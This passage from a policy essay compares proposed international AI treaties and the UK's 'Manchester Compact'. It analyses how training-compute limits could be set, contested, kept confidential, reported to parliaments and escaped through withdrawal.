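| What must states report? | Code, data and size of any training run above 10²² FLOP, in advance | Code and size of any run above 10²² FLOP, in advance, with supervised access to data | The amount and location of powerful hardware |
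| Who sees the reports? | The technical body, the US and China | The technical body, unless it finds a violation | International authorities |

In the first two drafts, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change the limit immediately when waiting would pose a security risk. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. A separate clause lets either government veto any decision by the technical body, so it is unclear whether one government could cancel an emergency change on the first day.

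In the draft on the book's website, the council spends up to 24 hours seeking consensus and then votes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. Ten members make a quorum and a tie counts as a rejection, so if only ten members attended, five states could end a global emergency limit.

Under Miotti's proposed treaty, the parties would review the limit at least once a year in Geneva, while an agency they had yet to create would be responsible for adjusting it. The treaty does not settle who prevails if the parties and the agency disagree. A yearly meeting may also be too slow. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who think a limit may need revising every couple of months. The technical body therefore needs some power to act between meetings.

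The explanation duties in these drafts are oddly assigned. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that sabotages or bombs a data centre to stop superintelligence must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. When the two governments propose an amendment, they must send every party their reasons and the effects they expect. The draft requires no such statement from a Director-General who changes the training limit, even though these changes would happen far more often than attacks or amendments.

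The other parties would also struggle to get an independent judgement. Any party can question another's compliance, and the accused state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. If that fails, the matter goes to the council. A complaint against China would therefore go to a council that can act only with China's consent.

### The Manchester Compact

The UK government is seeking a much looser agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, built on four guardrails set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

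- people can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The second guardrail is an explanation duty, but it applies to companies. The announcement includes no training limit, shared authority or voting rule, so governments have nothing to overrule yet.

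Britain aims to secure agreement on the Compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, when the summit will be in Manchester (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026)). Before the G20 meets in Miami, Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the effort needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the text.

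Burnham also had the institute publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). The letter resembles a central bank's open letter, except that a prime minister asked for it. A compact could make such letters routine by having each country's institute publish one after a serious incident. Scholefield and colleagues would go further and give an international network of these institutes authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable.

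### Ten parties and three objectors

Suppose a treaty has ten parties and its authority cuts the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Seven parties support the cut and three object.

Under a collective vote, the result depends on the majority the treaty requires. If the new limit needs approval to continue, seven votes are enough for a simple majority, which takes six, or a two-thirds majority, which takes seven, but not for the three-quarters majority that the South Pacific fisheries commission uses, which takes eight.

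Under a veto for major powers, the number of objectors hardly matters. Suppose two of the ten parties have a veto. If the three objectors were a random draw, the chance that they included at least one veto holder would be

1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) ≈ 53%

With five veto holders, the chance of a veto would be about 92%. In practice it would probably be higher, because the countries whose companies train the largest models would lose most from a lower limit and are also the most likely to hold a veto. With only two veto holders, if both supported the cut, it would stand even if all eight other parties objected.

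Under a reasoned objection procedure modelled on the fisheries one, each objector could seek an exemption by showing that the new limit was discriminatory or breached the treaty, and by offering an equivalent measure. If two of the three objectors argued only that the experts were too cautious, a review panel would reject their claims. If the third showed that the authority had exempted similar laboratories elsewhere, that party might keep the old limit on condition that foreign inspectors supervised each training run. Nine parties would then be under the new limit and one under a substitute.

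It would be harder to judge whether that substitute was equivalent than it is in a fishery. A fishing quota is a share of a total catch, so one country can catch what others leave. A training limit applies to each run separately, and one country's choice to train no large models doesn't make it safer for another to train one.

Three parties might also want a collective discussion instead of separate exemptions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in the text published by Justice Canada, lets any party request a special session of all the parties, but a majority must support the request, so three parties out of ten could not call a session on their own. An AI treaty could let three parties call a meeting without letting them reverse the decision.

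### Tightening and loosening

Now suppose that the authority raises the limit and the same three parties object.

| Rule | The authority tightens the limit | The authority loosens the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two-thirds | The new limit stays | The looser limit takes effect |
| Approval by three-quarters | The new limit lapses | The old limit stays |
| Veto, with a major power among the objectors | The new limit lapses | The old limit stays |
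| Veto, with no major power among the objectors | The new limit stays | The looser limit takes effect |
| Reasoned objection | Objectors may win exemptions | Objectors can keep to the old limit, but the others train larger models |

A reasoned objection can exempt a state from the burden of a tighter limit, but it gives almost no protection when the authority loosens the limit, because the state still faces the danger of models that others train. If the treaty kept this procedure for loosening, an objection would have to suspend the looser limit for everyone until the panel ruled.

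The voting rules have a different weakness, because a majority low enough to keep a stricter limit in force is also low enough to pass a looser one. A treaty can avoid this by using two thresholds. A stricter limit could start at once and continue unless six of the ten parties voted to end it. A looser limit could start only after eight had approved it, so three objectors could block a looser limit but not a stricter one.

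This arrangement would push the limit down over time, because five parties could keep a cut in force and three could block any increase. A cautious group might keep the limit low long after the danger had passed. The United States and China would also be unlikely to join a treaty that let smaller states halt their companies' work. Scher and colleagues put both countries in charge because no agreement could work without them.

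But under their draft, an emergency cut to the limit is easily reversed. They cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. If that trend continued, a model trained at an unchanged limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would be as capable as one that needs nine times as much computing power today. A government that blocked every cut would therefore in effect loosen the limit. The draft restricts research into better methods for this reason, but a single discovery can bring a large gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing power about 7.2-fold by the same estimate. After another discovery of that size, the Director-General could lower the limit to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but a month later either government could return it to 10²⁴ by withholding approval.

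A small change would remove this weakness. The emergency limit could stay in force until both governments agreed to end it. However, the Director-General could then impose a limit indefinitely with one government's support. The two governments appoint the Director-General together, which reduces the risk of bias, but neither could recall the Director-General alone.

Someone must also decide when AI has become safe enough to loosen the limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would have a new organisation propose the conditions for raising the limit, subject to the parties' agreement. He doubts that states would defer to an expert council, because they may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. He also points out that if loosening depended on there being no incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit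 could cause incidents deliberately.

His agreement would last five years. If the parties had not settled the conditions by then, they could agree to extend it by two years or end it. This seems risky because a state that wanted no limit could refuse every condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties approve the conditions, which would help if the same subset could also extend the agreement.

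### When one exemption undoes the protection

Exempting one country can leave every country exposed, depending on how much AI development takes place there. Suppose unrestricted training in the ten countries creates a 1% yearly risk of a global catastrophe, and the limit removes 90% of each country's contribution. If all ten comply, the risk falls to 0.1%. If they contribute equally and three are exempt, it is 0.37%. But if one country contributes half the risk and only that country is exempt, it is 0.55%. The exempt country's companies would also pull ahead of foreign rivals, giving other governments a reason to object next time.

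The best available reply is to require provisional compliance. An objecting state would have to obey the stricter limit while the panel reviewed its case, unlike a state that objects to a fishing quota. If the review took 45 days, a state with a good case would lose 45 days of large-scale training. This would harm its companies, but that harm would be much easier to repair than the release of a dangerous model. The duty to comply would need a fixed end date, because a slow panel could otherwise make a temporary restriction permanent.

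### Explanations that give away secrets

A government might refuse to explain its companies' training runs because the details are valuable to rivals. The two longer drafts handle this differently. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Inspectors can't take data out of a training facility, but the reports include code. An American company would have to accept that information about its methods could reach the Chinese government, and Chinese companies would face the same risk with the American government. In the draft on the book's website, the technical body keeps this information to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case every party receives enough to judge for itself. This protects companies better, but each government has to trust the inspectors as long as the body reports no violation.

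The authority's own explanation can be dangerous too. If the authority lowered the limit sevenfold and wrote that it had learned of a much more efficient training method, every laboratory would learn that such a method existed and roughly how efficient it was.

Confidential inspection reports would partly solve this, like a national authority's confidential annex. They would describe the method only as far as the council needed to judge the decision, and code and data would stay at the training site. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, must keep industrial secrets but still publishes regular, detailed reports. Their draft lets the Director-General inform other parties or the public when this may be needed to reduce the chance of human extinction. That is too narrow for a limit that binds every party, and all of them should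 get at least the reasons for it, even if only some see the evidence.

### Parliaments outside the room

The draft treaties direct reports to the technical body, the council or other states. A national legislature might learn of a new limit only when its government enforced it, and might never find out how its minister had voted. Parallel reporting would address this with little extra work. The authority would send its public letter to every party's legislature on the day it wrote to the governments, and each government would have 14 days to explain its vote to its legislature.

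A parliament should be able to question or even instruct its own minister, but not to cancel the authority's decision within its country. Otherwise, parliaments could make conflicting demands. The German judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases raised the same danger for the euro. Parallel reporting to national legislatures would also do little in a country such as China, whose legislature rarely challenges the government.

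### Leaving instead of overruling

A government that can't reverse a decision may leave the treaty. Withdrawal is a crude substitute for an override because it ends all of a state's obligations, even if the state objects to only one, and the state also loses its right to inspect rivals. Finke recounts that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that the treaty prevented it from developing defences against missile attack. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still do not recognise that withdrawal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the North Korean case as evidence that enforcement is hard and that a broken agreement can keep some influence.

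The two main proposals for an AI treaty differ on how easy it should be to leave. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice. In that time, the departing state must hand over or disable every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Afterwards, other states could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence. Finke recommends four months' notice, because a country outside the treaty could build a large data centre in about that time and the parties would need to respond. If no outside country could catch up, he would allow no withdrawal.

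Under Finke's terms, a state could leave on four months' notice, while a fisheries panel can take up to 135 days to rule on an objection. An AI treaty with such a short notice period would need a faster panel, because a state could otherwise leave before the panel ruled.

Strict exit terms would probably keep a small state in the treaty, but not a superpower. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and suggest that the United States and China could install switches to shut off each other's chips permanently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that international proposals rely on hardware controls that have not yet been developed to the necessary standard. Until they are, the main penalty for a superpower that leaves may be damage to its reputation.

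The ability to leave the treaty gives a superpower influence even without a formal veto. As in Lohmann's model of a central bank, the authority may avoid a limit that it expects to drive a major party out. A treaty can't remove that pressure, but it can make leaving slower and more public than objecting. It could require a state to explain its reasons at a special session before the notice period begins, and keep the limit binding until the notice expires.
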